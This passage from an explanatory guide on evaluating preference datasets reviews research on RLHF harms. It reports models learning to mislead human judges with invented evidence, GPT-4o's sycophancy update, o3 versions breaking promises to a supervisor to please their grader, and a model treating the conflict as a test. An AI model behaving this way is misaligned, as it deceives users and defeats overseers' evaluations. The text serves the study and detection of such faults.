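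The ranking of datasets also depended on the base model. TuluDPO came first of the five on all eight models, but ORPO beat UltraFeedback on three and lost to it on the other five. On SmolLM-3-3B, training on ORPO lowered the average by 0.9 points, while training on TuluDPO raised it by 4.3. These results compare whole datasets rather than annotators, because the prompts, responses, labels and sizes all differ. TuluDPO has about 270,000 pairs and ORPO about 40,000.

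Testing several base models can also help confirm a small effect. Djuhera and colleagues built their own mixture from the five datasets. Adding 3,000 pairs to a version with 187,000 raised the average score of every base model by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Any one of these gains could be due to chance. But if the extra pairs had no effect, the probability that all six models added after the mixture was designed would improve is only about 1 in 64.

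Some kinds of harm don't appear in general benchmarks. *Predictive data debugging*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes DPO training on the Tulu 3 data and on Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the OLMo models. General performance improved, but the models became less robust to certain harmful requests.

### When judges make the annotators' mistakes

Blind judging doesn't help if the judges have the same weaknesses as the annotators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

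The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on LMArena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

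Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students who knew Python then judged whether the models' answers from before and after training were correct. They had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 for each program, and earned more for correct judgments. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that people accepted |
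|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. In the first, people judging the trained model did worse than chance.

The trained models had become more persuasive. On the reading task, they invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the judges wrote. Less effort by the judges doesn't explain the result, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate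 and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

These were small models by current standards, the judges had little time, and the programming reward only imitated human judgment, so the rates may differ for newer models or for judges with better tools. A developer comparing A and B should still include some prompts with checkable answers, and have experts judge a sample without a time limit. If B's policy wins 52.5% of votes but is right no more often than A's, it may be winning because its answers are more persuasive. An AI judge trained on similar labels can be misled in the same way.

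A problem of this kind reached the public in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

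The training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's account includes no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Still, user approval influenced both the training and the decision to launch, which is similar to having a supplier's annotators judge the policy trained on their own labels.

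OpenAI now lets concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI's first statement on the update, adds that no single default personality can suit the preferences of 500 million weekly users, which is another reason not to rely on an average vote alone.

### Models that learn to please their grader

A model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even against the wishes of its users or developer. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, such a model looks the same as one that does what its developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

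Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model ignores the grader, the first copy should not break the promise more often than the second.

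The tested models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models' behavior also moved towards the grader's preference as training continued, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

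These results show one way a policy can score well without sharing the developer's aims. The o3 run was not an experiment on human preference data, however, so they don't show that human labels have the same effect. Models can also recognise this kind of experiment. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. A developer comparing two policies should therefore use prompts that resemble ordinary use and don't mention judges or scores.

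### Tracing a result to particular labels

If one dataset produces a worse policy, the developer will want to know which labels are responsible. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that the final policy's performance is too delayed and noisy a measure for judging an individual annotator, but researchers have had some success tracing specific faults to groups of labels.

One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply them to reward models. The developer first collects a small set of trusted pairs. The influence of a training label is then

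−(gradient of the trusted pairs' loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each model parameter changes, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the label makes the model worse on the trusted pairs.

Suppose a reward model has a single parameter, a bonus for the longer response, and training sets it to 0 because half the labels favour longer responses. The model then predicts 50% for every pair. A label that favours the longer response has a gradient of −0.5, and a trusted pair in which the shorter response is better has a gradient of +0.5. The curvature is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The label's influence is −0.5 × (1/0.25) × (−0.5) = +1, so it is harmful as judged by the trusted pair. A label that favours the shorter response has an influence of −1.

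A real reward model has too many parameters for this calculation. The one that Min and colleagues used had 42 million trainable parameters, so H would have almost two quadrillion entries. They approximated H and compressed the gradient for each label from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 labels, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores took 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours. Checking the same labels for a second bias should take little extra time, because it can reuse the compressed gradients.

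To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses. The method gave a randomly chosen flipped label a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 80% of the time. The figure was 71% for labels flipped to favour flattery, and about 60% for other methods that score each label. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. When the trusted pairs came from HelpSteer2, the method's rate fell to 62%.

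They then looked for mistakes in the original labels. People judged that 47 of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence were wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. To find 47 mistakes by random selection, people would have to check about 360 labels. But 38 of the flagged labels were correct and 15 were ties, so a developer should have people review flagged labels before changing them.

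Influence scores might also help a supplier correct its annotators. In a simulation, Min and colleagues gave an expert and a non-expert different weights for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. They used the expert's 432 labels to find the most helpful and most harmful of the non-expert's 8,218 labels, then adjusted the non-expert's weights. Agreement with the expert rose by 15.8%, but the reward model's accuracy by only 2.2%. Real annotators may find it harder to adjust, since they don't follow a formula.

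Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a fault in the policy itself, whereas all these experiments trace faults in a reward model. During DPO training, the language model OLMo 2 7B had begun to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, though it had refused the same requests before.

The researchers recorded the model's activations for its responses from before and after DPO, and averaged the difference over 150 prompts to get a direction that represents the new behaviour. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they calculated the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely that difference matched the direction. In most of the top pairs, the preferred response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused.

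They then retrained the model on altered versions of the dataset. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%, with no loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following and excessive refusal. Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced it by 78%, but slightly lowered the mathematics score. Twenty AI models had written all the responses, and removing the pairs from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. A developer with human labels could try the same test on each supplier or annotator.

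| Way of ranking the 378,000 pairs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Comparing activations | about $30 |
| Comparing gradients | about $320 |
| Having an AI model judge each pair | $500 |

The cheapest method reduced the behaviour most when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when they removed the fewest pairs. The prices exclude retraining the model to confirm the result, and the $30 price also excludes finding the behaviour and building the direction. Goodfire suggests that many of the top-ranked pairs are mislabelled, but that depends on the developer's standard. One of these pairs has a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which some developers would allow.

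A behavior such as writing longer answers may come from a slight tendency in most of the dataset rather than from a few thousand pairs. In that case, removing the top-ranked pairs would leave most of the cause in place.

Similar calculations may predict unwanted effects before any training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during initial fine-tuning but weaker during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from activations on the preference pairs alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. A buyer could use this method to screen a delivery, then train a policy to check the effects that matter most.
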